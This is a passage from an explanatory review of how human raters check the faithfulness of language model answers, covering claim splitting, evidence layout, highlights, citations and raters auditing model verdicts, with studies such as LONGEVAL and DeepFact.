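People who check the claims a model has extracted find few serious mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense on their own, and the model had missed three claims.

Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 short stretches of veterinary answers and found problems with how 11 of them had been split into claims. The meaning had shifted slightly in five, three still contained more than one claim, two had unclear references and one produced an uninformative claim. When the researchers corrected the claims and had their automatic checker score them again, the scores changed by an average of 0.07 for the 11 faulty cases and 0.006 across all 120.

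These small averages are reassuring for comparisons between models, but they are less informative about individual answers, particularly under a strict rule, where one altered claim can turn a pass into a fail. A slight shift in meaning could also matter a great deal in medicine, for example if "adults with healthy kidneys" became "adults", even though most of the claim would still be right.

Missing claims are harder to notice than garbled ones. A rater who reads an odd claim can report it, but nothing on the screen shows where one is missing. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people judged how well a model had split short texts. Their scores for the quality of the listed claims correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.58 for their estimates of how many claims were missing. To find a missing claim, a person has to compare the whole text with the whole list, which is much of the work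 that splitting was meant to remove.

People do not divide text in exactly the same way either. Raters in *VISTA* could add, edit or delete claims that a program had suggested. On average, two raters shared 75% of all the claims that either had listed. If each listed seven claims, for example, they would have six in common. The overlap might have been smaller without the program's list. Differences in how raters divide an answer affect the mean because each extra claim changes the denominator. An answer with one error scores 0.83 if it has six claims and 0.88 if it has eight.

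### How finely to split

Most of the evidence on how finely to split an answer comes from automatic checkers. Magomere and colleagues compared several ways of dividing text in six test settings, with Wikipedia or web search results as the source material. They scored each method by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported text.

| Method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
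|---|---|---|
| Split only when a trained program chooses to | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues' program | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| Split into the smallest possible facts | 22.9 | 65.5 |

On one set of long chatbot answers, the program that rarely split answers caught 8% of those with unsupported content, while Magomere and colleagues' program caught 50%. The methods also used different models and training, so the number of claims may not be the only reason for the differences. The method that split answers most finely produced many overlapping or trivial claims, such as the statement that a certain date is a date. Three of the researchers confirmed this in a blind review of the claims from 429 sentences.

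Splitting an answer into too many claims could also make human raters less accurate and slower. Under the strict rule, each extra claim is another chance to wrongly reject a sound answer. A rater who wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims will fail about 15% of sound answers with eight claims and 37% of those with 23. The *LONGEVAL* raters typically needed 41 seconds per claim. At that rate, eight claims take about five and a half minutes and 23 take almost 16.

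The passages that accompany each claim matter as much as the number of claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. Three doctoral students judged these against news articles and marked the sentences that decided each verdict. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81. The researchers then gave a language model different combinations of this material and asked it whether each full rumour was true.

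| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The full rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Smaller claims with the students' verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Smaller claims with the students' verdicts, and only the relevant evidence for each | 0.63 |
| Smaller claims with only the relevant evidence, but no verdicts | 0.55 |

Splitting gave a clear benefit only when the model had both the relevant evidence and the students' verdicts. The gain from repeating all the evidence was too small to rule out chance. On a second dataset, which had no human verdicts on the smaller claims, splitting with repeated evidence reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

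These scores describe a model, and a human rater may react differently. But if a rating form shows all the passages beside every claim, the rater has to repeat the same search for each claim. The form only removes the need to remember earlier verdicts. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether smaller claims would help human fact-checkers or just add to their cognitive load.

Selecting the relevant evidence in advance also risks leaving out something the rater needs. For claim 5, a careless selection might include "80 mg of Dalvorin a day" but leave out "healthy kidneys", and the rater would have no way to spot the mistake.

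### Dividing the work among several raters

If a task is too much for one person's working memory, several people might manage it together. Cognitive load theorists call this the collective working memory effect. A group can divide the elements of a problem among its members, but explaining things to each other and coordinating their work takes effort, which the theory calls transaction costs. A group should do better than an individual only when dividing the problem saves more effort than working together adds.

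Kirschner, Paas and Kirschner (2011), in *Task complexity as a driver for collaborative learning efficiency*, tested this with 83 Dutch secondary school pupils learning about heredity. The pupils worked alone or in groups of three. Simple problems required them to combine three pieces of information, such as the parents' eye colours and which colour is dominant, while complex problems required nine. On the complex problems, groups scored higher and reported less mental effort. On the simple problems, neither measure differed significantly.

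This experiment is more relevant to raters than most classroom research because the difference appeared in the pupils' answers during the task. When the pupils later took a test alone, those who had worked in groups did not score significantly higher.

Paid rating may not show the same gain, for several reasons. The pupils could not write anything down, which made the complex problems harder for those working alone. The researchers also kept transaction costs low by allowing only talk about the task and setting problems with one correct answer. Each condition had just seven groups, and the researchers counted every pupil separately in their analysis, although group members had worked together. A group of three also uses three times as much paid time as one person, so a developer would want to know whether it does better than three raters who work alone and then vote, which the experiment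 did not test.

Raters who share a job usually don't talk to each other, so they form a collective working memory only in a loose sense. How much this matters depends on whether the project divides the claims or the passages among them.

Raters don't need to coordinate if each gets different claims and all the passages, because whoever checks claim 5 still sees everything relevant to it. The main drawback is that every rater has to read the same passages. In *LONGEVAL*, raters without highlights took about 116 seconds per claim for the first five claims of a summary, then sped up as they became familiar with the source. If later claims take 40 seconds each, one rater would finish 20 claims in about 20 minutes. Four raters with five claims each would finish in about 10 minutes but use about 39 minutes of paid time in total.

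If each rater gets all the claims but different passages, the raters may be unable to spot a claim that wrongly combines facts from separate passages. Suppose the first rater has passages A and B and finds the 80 mg dose, while the second has C and D and finds that adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin. Each reports partial support, and a formula that adds up the parts will accept claim 5. Four of the six possible pairs of passages are split between the raters, so neither rater sees both passages. With ten passages divided equally between two raters, 25 of the 45 pairs are split.

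The raters in this example would have to tell each other that the trial included only people with healthy kidneys and that the clinic's guidance gives no dose. But in the heredity experiment, each group had a booklet with all the information it needed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting several raters discuss the same passages than for giving each rater a different part of the evidence.

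Dividing the claims among raters also leaves fewer verdicts for measuring agreement. Akhter and colleagues had more than one person judge 300 of their 1,169 claims and gave each of the others to a single person. They could measure agreement on only about a quarter of the claims and had to assume that the students applied the same standards to the rest. *VeriTrail* avoided this problem by having every rater judge all the claims, in two batches over five days to reduce fatigue.

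When there are too many passages for one person, a project could ask each rater to copy out any conditions attached to the evidence and pass these notes to someone who decides on the claim. For claim 5, the notes might be "80 mg, healthy kidneys only" and "moderate kidney disease, no dose given". The final rater would then compare two short lines instead of four passages. But this would work only if the earlier raters realised that the patients' kidney health was worth writing down.

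## Placing the evidence next to the claim

Claim 5 has to stay whole, but a designer can still change where its evidence appears. To judge the claim, a rater has to connect a dose in passage B with a group of patients in passage C, and most screens show these passages as separate blocks of text. In cognitive load theory, the effort of finding and matching them is extraneous load, so placing the claim and its evidence together should make the check easier, which could make it faster, more accurate or both. When researchers have tried this with people checking text, the checks have usually become faster, but accuracy has sometimes risen, sometimes stayed level and sometimes fallen.

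### Passages that complement or repeat each other

The geometry lessons that once seemed to threaten cognitive load theory led to the discovery of split attention. In 1988, Tarmizi and Sweller found that worked examples about circles helped pupils once the solution steps appeared on the diagram, next to the angles they described.

In 1991 Chandler and Sweller tested the limits of this remedy in six experiments with lessons on electrical engineering and biology. The first ran for three months in an industrial training centre and used diagrams and texts that made no sense separately. Trainees who were given the two combined did better throughout. Combining the sources gave no advantage when each made sense by itself. In three further experiments, adding a commentary to a diagram that was already clear made learning worse, even when the commentary was inside the diagram. This is the redundancy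 effect, in which the reader works to match two sources and gains nothing from it.

A rater needs both passages B and C to judge claim 5, so the remedy for split attention applies and the passages belong side by side. Chandler and Sweller found no benefit from combining sources that each made sense alone, as these do. But their trainees had to understand the material, and a rater can understand either passage alone without being able to judge claim 5.

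Passages A and D repeat each other for claim 2, but the rater still needs D for claim 4. Redundancy therefore depends on the claim as well as the passages, so a designer can't decide once for the whole answer which passages are redundant. A screen could instead show one supporting sentence for each claim and put any repetitions behind a link.

### How well the classroom effect holds up

In 2006 the educational researcher Paul Ginns combined the results of many experiments on split attention. According to *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure*, he found that learners with combined material scored 0.85 standard deviations higher on average than learners who had the sources apart. This would put the average learner with combined material ahead of about 80% of the other group. The advantage was 0.78 for complex material and only 0.28 for simple material, and the smaller difference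 could be due to chance. This fits the theory, which predicts that a better layout will help more with claim 5 than with claim 2.

Schroeder and Cenkci confirmed the effect in a second meta-analysis in 2018. They also found that it was smaller on computer screens, where raters work, than on paper. In *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (2020), they reviewed 41 comparisons and found that measures of load mostly did not show the expected drop in extraneous load, which cast doubt on the usual explanation. They suggest that a combined layout may instead encourage people to connect the sources.

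If they are right, putting passages together could mislead a rater. A pupil benefits from connecting a label to part of a diagram because the two belong together. But claim 5 is wrong because it connects a dose to a group of patients when the passages don't. A screen that places "80 mg of Dalvorin a day" beside "adults with moderate kidney disease" might make that connection look correct. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters, but the risk is a reason to show whole sentences, including the words "healthy kidneys", instead of short matching phrases.

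Several recent experiments have found that placing sources close together does not improve learning. In three experiments reported in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (2019), Pouw and colleagues varied the distance between sources. When people had to combine a picture with a written text, a greater distance slowed them down but did not hurt their performance on a memory task they did at the same time. In a more realistic lesson, people with separate sources moved their eyes between text and picture less often but learned just as much. The slowdown is more relevant to raters than the learning result, because their job includes matching sources and they take no test afterward.

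In *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024) asked 146 university students to study a text and picture about the kidney's filtering units for 12 minutes. The text was beside the picture for half the students and inside it for the rest. The researchers also varied the size of the display, because they had previously found the split-attention effect on large sheets of paper but not on ordinary A4. Neither layout nor size made a detectable difference to memory, comprehension or reported load. Average scores on the 24-question comprehension test ranged from 9.2 to 10.4 across the four groups. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

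According to the same article, split attention usually does harm when the material is complex, neither source is enough by itself, and the learner knows little about the subject and has limited working memory. Most of these conditions would probably hold for an untrained rater checking claim 5.

It is less clear how to apply the remedy to prose, because most of the experiments paired text with pictures. A label on a diagram can go next to the part it names, but four passages of prose have no such obvious arrangement, and the same sentence may belong beside several claims.

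Crowding the evidence together can also cause problems. In *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure*, 98 students studied a diagram of a nerve connection with 21 labels, and another 85 took part in a second experiment. Students were best at applying what they had learned when the labels were at a medium distance from the diagram. When the labels were very close to the diagram, they were also close to each other, and the researchers suspect that students kept glancing at the wrong ones. A rating screen that packed all four Dalvorin passages around claim 5 would likewise put information about drowsiness and meal times right next to the dose.

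### Highlights in a long document

Designers can leave the source in its original order and highlight the sentences that matter for each claim. Krishna and colleagues tested this in *LONGEVAL* with 100 claims from summaries of roughly 5,000-word science fiction stories. Half of the claims contained a planted error. Raters worked without highlights, with highlights from a program, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

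| | No highlights | Program's highlights | Researchers' highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median time per claim, all claims | 41.4 seconds | 48.2 seconds | 40.4 seconds |
| Median time per claim, first five claims | 115.6 seconds | 84.6 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Even the researchers' own highlights did not improve accuracy. Raters without highlights made only about seven mistakes per 100 claims, so there was little room for improvement, and the planted errors were simpler than claim 5. The experiment is therefore better evidence about time than about accuracy.

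Across all claims, the researchers' highlights saved one second per claim, and the program's highlights added almost seven. But on the first five claims of a summary, the researchers' highlights nearly halved the time, saving more than four minutes in total. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to learning, because after several claims raters knew the story well enough to find the evidence themselves, and the highlights became one more thing to look at.

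The value of highlights therefore depends on how many claims a rater checks against the same source. A rater who judges 20 claims about one long report will soon know where things are. A rater who gets a new answer and a new set of long documents every few minutes never gets past the slow early stage, so good highlights could save time all day. With passages as short as the Dalvorin ones, highlights would save little searching in either case.

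Five raters from the main *LONGEVAL* study, who had seen highlights with real model summaries, also described how they used the highlights. Four found them useful only sometimes, mostly when the summary was correct and copied the source closely. One complained that highlights left out details such as a character's name, and another said they mixed up similar objects from different parts of the source. Three said they could not have judged the claims from the highlights alone. Krishna and colleagues recommend that raters read the whole document, because relying solely on highlights could bias their judgements.

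### Good and bad highlights

Another experiment found gains in both time and accuracy. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, had four research students check 76 sentences from summaries of dialogues and meetings. In one version, clicking on a sentence highlighted the related source sentences, which people had chosen by hand. Different students judged the same summary with and without highlights.

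The highlights cut the average time per sentence by 30%, from 108 to 76 seconds. They also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences, from 77.9% to 82.1%. The researchers left four ambiguous sentences out of the accuracy figures, so a few verdicts could account for the gain.

The learning effect explains the difference in time between Ernst and colleagues' study and *LONGEVAL* better than the quality of the highlights does. Ernst and colleagues' raters judged only two or three sentences per document, so they had no chance to learn the document. In *LONGEVAL*, too, hand-picked highlights saved a great deal of time on the first few claims. Ernst and colleagues suggest that their results were better because their highlights were better, citing complaints from *LONGEVAL*'s raters. But those complaints were about highlights chosen by a program,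 and *LONGEVAL*'s hand-picked highlights did not raise accuracy either.

The gain in accuracy may partly reflect how the highlights were chosen. Whenever a summary sentence was unfaithful, the people choosing the highlights saw an explanation of the error before they looked for the relevant source text. If they had been told that claim 5 gave kidney patients a dose from a trial in healthy people, they would naturally have highlighted "healthy kidneys". On a real project, nobody has that explanation before the rater starts, and anyone who could supply perfect highlights would already have done most of the checking.

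Ernst and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with highlights from a model, Gemini 2.0. Two raters checked summaries of 14 documents. Average time again fell by more than a quarter, from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy dropped from 77% to 68%. The raters found the model's highlights less focused and often spread over several paragraphs. With so few raters and documents, the drop in accuracy could be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who measured only time would have judged the two kinds of highlight about equally good.

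In a separate comparison with sentences that people had chosen, Gemini 2.0 found on average 69% of the relevant sentences, and 60% of those it picked were relevant. The irrelevant sentences give the rater more to read. The missing ones are more dangerous, because nothing on the screen shows that they were left out. Gemini 2.0 is an old model, and newer ones probably choose better sentences.

### Showing less of the source

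A designer can also remove most of the source and show only an extract. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options in an experiment with 162 members of the public, who checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group of 54 saw the full article, and another saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. (The last group read a model's explanation, a form of help that raises different problems.)

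Correct verdicts took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article and 33.0 seconds with the three paragraphs. The group with the paragraphs also reported less workload, 9.7 compared with 11.6 on a scale from 0 to 20. Its accuracy was slightly lower (83.1% compared with 85.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as where a study took place. People with the full text did somewhat better on lists and summaries that drew on more of the article, but this difference was also not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

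The last result is what the theory predicts for claims that join passages. The search program picked each paragraph by how well it matched the answer and did not check whether the paragraphs together were enough to judge the answer. If the Dalvorin trial report had described its participants in one paragraph and the dose in another, the program could easily have left out the one about participants.

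Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, compared showing crowd workers whole web pages with showing them summaries written by a language model. In each version, 100 workers rated the truthfulness of political statements on a six-point scale. Individual workers matched the expert's rating 31% of the time in both versions, compared with 17% for random guessing. With the summaries, workers could complete about 15% more ratings in the same time.

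Workers with summaries also agreed with each other more, but they were no more accurate. People who read the same short summary may form the same impression, right or wrong.

The comparison also has limits as a guide to checking faithfulness. The workers judged whether statements were true, so they could draw on their own opinions as well as the evidence. About 85% of the time, they opened no source beyond the first in the list, so the experiment mostly compared one web page with one summary. A summary can also leave out a condition such as "healthy kidneys", as a careless selection of evidence can.

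### Why missing support is hard to highlight

One highlighted sentence can confirm that a claim is supported, even if the program missed other evidence. But if the program highlights nothing useful, the rater has to check the rest of the source to find out whether there is no support or the program missed it. *LONGEVAL*'s raters searched the whole story by keyword before marking a claim as incorrect.

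Suppose an answer generator produces 100 claims, of which 80 are supported, and the program finds the supporting sentence for 90% of those 80. The rater sees good evidence for 72 claims and none for the other 28, of which 20 are unsupported and eight are supported claims that the program missed. If the rater rejects all 28, eight of the rejections (29%) are wrong. This share grows as models improve. If only two of the 100 claims lacked support, about five in six rejections would be wrong. The rater can avoid these mistakes by searching the passages, but then the highlights save no time on the claims where errors are most likely.

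The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows a pattern of this kind. People with the full article and people with three paragraphs were almost equally accurate overall, but those with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, while those with three paragraphs accepted 64.7%. Because about 70% of the answers were correct, we can use these figures to work out how often each group accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

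| | Full article | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 74% | 81% |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 9% | 16% |

People with the extract seem to have treated missing evidence as a reason to reject. This helped them catch wrong answers but also made them reject more correct ones. With 30% of answers wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out. If only 2% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 91% with the full article and 84% with the extract. A test with many planted errors can therefore make extracts look better than they would be in ordinary work.

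Highlights inside the answer, however, can make people more likely to accept errors. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that makes a model mark the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. People checked 240 answers to arithmetic and reading problems, half of them marked, and took nearly 25% less time with the marks. The marks helped them recognise correct answers but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A marked fact shows that the model used something from the question, but people can easily mistake this for a sign that the reasoning is sound. *HoT* also cites a 2019 study of text classification in which good highlights saved time but poor ones made people less accurate.

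Ernst and colleagues offer a partial solution. Most tools highlight nothing for an unsupported claim, but theirs marks source text that helps the rater see what is wrong. They divide this text into categories, which two experts applied to the unfaithful sentences in 45 summaries. The examples in the table are from the Dalvorin passages.

| What the tool highlights | Example | Share of unfaithful sentences |
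|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | The claim is "Take Dalvorin on an empty stomach", and passage A says to take it with food. | 11% |
| A near match | Claim 5 gives 80 mg to kidney patients, and passage B describes 80 mg in people with healthy kidneys. | 36% |
| The place where support should be | Claim 5 gives kidney patients a dose, and passage C discusses those patients without giving one. | 36% |
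| Nothing | The claim is "Dalvorin first went on sale in 2019", and no passage mentions this. | 17% |

For claim 5, a good tool would mark both the near match in B and the gap in C. The rater could then see the mismatch in patients without having to remember it. That comparison is the one that overloads working memory, so this is probably the best use of highlights for false combinations.

In theory, perfect highlights of this kind would make the rest of the document unnecessary. Ernst and colleagues require that, once the rater has seen the highlighted sentences, the remaining text add no information about whether the claim is faithful. A rater cannot check this without reading the remaining text. The tool can show a likely error quickly, but the rater must still either trust the tool or search the rest of the document before concluding that nothing else supports the claim.

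### Citations, quotes and scores

Many chatbots now attach evidence to their answers. The simplest form is an inline citation, which shortens the rater's search by identifying the document to open but doesn't show that the document supports the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven models in which the sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. Newer models probably do better, but the paper also describes research that found a model's decision to add a citation was separate from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

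A quote narrows the search to a sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, a program checks that the quote appears word for word in the source, and a language model then judges whether the quoted words are enough to support the claim. Claim 5 shows why both checks are necessary. A chatbot could support it with "took 80 mg of Dalvorin a day" from passage B and "Adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin" from passage C. Both quotes are exact, but the first starts just after the words that would expose the error.

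*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system that links evidence to even smaller pieces of text. SymGen writes about structured data, such as basketball statistics. Where the text should say "Portland", the model writes the name of the field that holds the visiting team's city, and a program fills in the value. Readers can point at any linked word or number to see where it came from. In a study with human checkers, these links cut the average checking time by 20%.

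In a sample of 20 match reports, more than 99% of the links also pointed to the right field. A program that searched the data for the same value got only 35% to 46% right, because the same number often appears in several places. But the data in a table has labelled fields, which prose passages lack. Even a perfect link only proves where a number came from. If "80 mg" in claim 5 linked to the dose in the trial report, the link would be correct and the claim would still be wrong.

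Some systems use colour to show how closely text matches its source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave 26 media professionals a writing assistant that quoted research documents. One version underlined each quote in green, yellow or red to show how close the match was, and a click opened the document at that point. People pointed at citations and quotes about six times as often as in the plain version. They also opened more documents, 2.6 on average compared with 1.8, but this difference could have been chance, and they did not find checking significantly easier. The study did not measure how many errors they caught.

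The coloured warnings were reliable. The researchers reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotes and confirmed that 79 were wrong, mostly because the model had invented them or named the wrong source. They did not review the more than 1,200 green quotes. Green meant a close match in wording, so both quotes for claim 5 would have been green.

Factuality scores are a program's estimates of how well each part of an answer agrees with the source. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of showing these scores in two experiments with 208 IBM employees. Participants preferred the version that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, they also rated the answer easier to check with the colours than without, at an average of 4.7 out of 7 compared with 4.3. In the second, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Printing a number on every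 word made checking seem harder than showing no scores.

Nearly all the designs raised people's trust in the system, even though about half of the answer in the first experiment was inaccurate. The increase may have been reasonable, because the scores flagged the errors correctly. People who first thought the answer was accurate tended to trust the system less after seeing the scores, while those who had noticed errors tended to trust it more. But Do and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy, and they set the scores in their first experiment by hand. Raters on a real project would see some wrong scores, which makes a score much more like a suggested verdict than a piece of evidence.

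### Raters who arrange the evidence themselves

Raters can also reorganise the evidence themselves. Cognitive load theorists have taught students to do this with poorly arranged lessons, and call the benefit the self-management effect. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had previously studied whether students could reduce split attention by pointing at related parts of a text and a picture. The 2024 experiment ruled out most ways of managing a bad layout, because students could not take notes, move the mouse or zoom in, all of which a rater at a desk can do.

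Self-management avoids the main weakness of highlights and extracts, because nobody has to choose the relevant text in advance. The rater starts with complete passages, pulls out what matters for the claim and can go back for more. *LONGEVAL*'s raters worked partly this way. Almost all of them thought they needed to read the whole source first, and they then searched it for names and synonyms.

Training could make such habits more systematic by teaching raters a rule, such as copying every number from a passage together with the people it applies to. For claim 5, the rater would write "80 mg, healthy kidneys" under "80 mg, moderate kidney disease", and the mismatch would be visible at once. Because the rule applies to every number, it works even when the rater doesn't suspect an error.

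The rule takes time, though, and most of the numbers a rater copies out will be correct. Raters whose pay or ratings depend on speed would have a strong reason to skip it. The rule also catches only errors that involve numbers. If the answer said that drowsiness was the most common side effect in the 12-week trial, the rater would have nothing to copy, and would need a broader habit of asking which passage each part of a claim came from.

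## Raters who review a model's verdict

Highlights and extracts help a rater find evidence but leave the verdict to the rater. A project can also have a model judge each claim first. The model gives a verdict, its reasons and the text it relied on, and the rater accepts or rejects the verdict.

For claim 5, a good model might write, "Not supported. The people who took 80 mg had healthy kidneys, and the clinic's guidance gives no dose." The rater no longer has to find these facts or think to compare them. The model has done that search, which cognitive load theory counts as extraneous load. It has also lowered intrinsic load, because checking a stated reason is a narrower task than deciding whether anything in four passages supports the claim.

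Suppose the model writes "Supported" and gives exact quotes about the 80 mg dose and about kidney patients taking Dalvorin, but leaves out the words "healthy kidneys". A rater who checks only the quotes will accept the error. To catch it, the rater has to go back to the passages and make the full comparison while the screen shows an argument for the wrong answer.

Cognitive load theory predicts that a model's help will leave the rater with spare working memory, but not whether the rater will use it to compare the claim with the passages or move on to the next claim.

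### DeepFact's audit rounds

The specialists in *DeepFact*, who scored 60.8% on the hidden items when they worked alone, later audited the verdicts of three AI checkers that had judged the same claims. Where a checker disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist read its reasons and changed the verdict only if the checker had the stronger case. The next audit started from the revised verdicts. The specialists didn't know how good each checker was, and the researchers told them that both the checkers' verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

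The first checker was a general search agent. The second and third were versions of the study's own checker, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them.

| Stage | Checker's model | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
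| Second audit | GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

These shares imply that each claim took a little over half as long to check in the first audit as it did originally, and about 30% as long in the later audits. The researchers also calculated that accuracy would still have reached 85.3% by the third audit if the specialists had settled only a random half of the disputes.

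*DeepFact* breaks down how often the specialist and the checker were right. Its totals match the accuracy before and after the first audit, so the percentages can be converted into counts out of 143 items.

| Specialist alone | Checker | Specialist after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
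| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

When the specialist had been wrong and the checker was right, the specialist switched in 32 of 40 cases (80%). When the specialist had been right and the checker was wrong, the checker misled them in four of 23 cases (about 17%). Accepting every verdict would score 100% on both measures, and ignoring the checker would score 0%. The specialists were telling good arguments from bad ones, although with only 23 cases the true rate of being misled could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

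The specialists settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly (81%), whereas always siding with the checker would have settled 40 correctly (63%). Across all the items, the checker alone was right 73% of the time, so the specialists' audited verdicts were more accurate than either the specialists or the checker working alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is possible when people and models make different mistakes. The audit could not correct the 16 items that both the specialists and the checker got wrong, because their matching verdicts raised no dispute.

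### Other explanations for the gain

The specialists saw the same claims up to four times. By the third audit they knew the reports and much of the literature, and some of them might have corrected their mistakes on a second look without help. *DeepFact* had no comparison group of specialists who rechecked their own verdicts without a model. A dispute itself also shows the specialist which claims to recheck.

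The checkers also improved between audits, and from the second audit onwards the specialists had to write their own reasons when they changed a verdict, which may have made them think harder. In a separate test, models audited one another without humans, and the results were always more accurate than the audited model alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining two searches, whether a person or a model combines them.

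The hidden items may also have been easier for the checkers than real errors. A planted error usually conflicts with a source that a search can find. Real errors can be subtler, and a checker may misread a paper in the same way as the model that wrote the report.

Most of the hidden items contained errors, so specialists who became more willing to reject claims would also have scored higher. After the third audit, the specialists were still wrong on 13 items, and *DeepFact* doesn't report how many of these were among the 23 sound ones. The rise to 90.9% shows that the whole procedure worked on these items, but it can't be credited to the models' help alone.

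### Lower load or judgement handed over

A rater who works faster with a model's help may have less to hold in mind, or may be accepting the model's verdict without judging the claim. To tell these apart, a researcher can divide the claims into those the model got right and those it got wrong, and compare raters' accuracy with and without help on each group. In either case, accuracy should rise on the claims the model got right. On the claims it got wrong, accuracy should hold steady or rise if the help only lowers load, and fall if raters are deferring to the model.

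In *DeepFact*'s first audit, specialists' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% on the items the checker got right and fell from 59% to 49% on those it got wrong. Accuracy on the second group was almost certain not to rise, because the audit had specialists reconsider a verdict only when it differed from the checker's. The fall came from four items on which specialists adopted the checker's wrong verdict, compared with 32 that the checker helped them correct.

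Overall accuracy can hide a much worse exchange. If a is the share of claims the model gets right, then

overall accuracy = a × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

A good model's accuracy, *a*, is close to 1, so raters can lose nearly all their ability to catch its mistakes while their overall accuracy goes up.

Agreement with the model is even less informative. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, human judges on 14 topics saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They matched it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for judges who worked from scratch on 22 other topics. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) was about 0.57 with the label and 0.33 without it. Without known answers, we can't tell whether the label helped judges with passages they would otherwise have misread, whether they deferred to it, or whether their topics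 were easier.

The judges still overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was badly wrong. They chose "no support" where it had chosen "full support" in about 6% of cases under both methods. Most of the extra agreement involved "partial support", the vaguest of the three labels. A second person rejudged some of the pairs but looked only at disagreements, so nobody rechecked the GPT-4o labels that the first judges had accepted, where over-reliance would show up.

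### Convincing wrong explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups, to decide whether difficult claims were true. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Some workers saw ten retrieved passages, and others saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. The table shows workers' accuracy separately for claims where GPT-3.5's verdict was right and claims where it was wrong, even for workers who never saw the explanation.

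| What workers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Workers with the explanation took about one minute per claim and those with the passages took about two and a half, yet their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people who had no help, which the overall figures don't show. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably weren't checking the doubtful ones more carefully.

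Many workers said they found an explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. When workers recognized that an explanation was wrong, the most common reason (41% of the time) was that it contradicted itself. The false case for claim 5 has exact quotes and no contradiction, so it would give these workers little reason to doubt it.

Adding the passages didn't solve the problem. Workers who had both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those with passages alone. They were still less accurate when the explanation was wrong, although with groups this small the difference could be chance. In cognitive load theory's terms, someone who reads both carefully has more to process than someone who reads only the passages.

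GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a better model would be wrong less often. If its verdicts were 95% correct and people behaved the same way, those reading explanations would be right about 84% of the time and those reading passages about 78%. But those reading explanations would still be right on only 35% of the claims that the model got wrong. The model alone would be more accurate than either group, so the only reason to pay for the human check would be to catch the model's mistakes.

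The workers had less protection against a wrong explanation than *DeepFact*'s specialists because they knew little about many of the topics and hadn't reached their own verdict before seeing the model's. They were also judging truth, so some relied on personal knowledge that a faithfulness check would exclude.

### Evidence without a verdict

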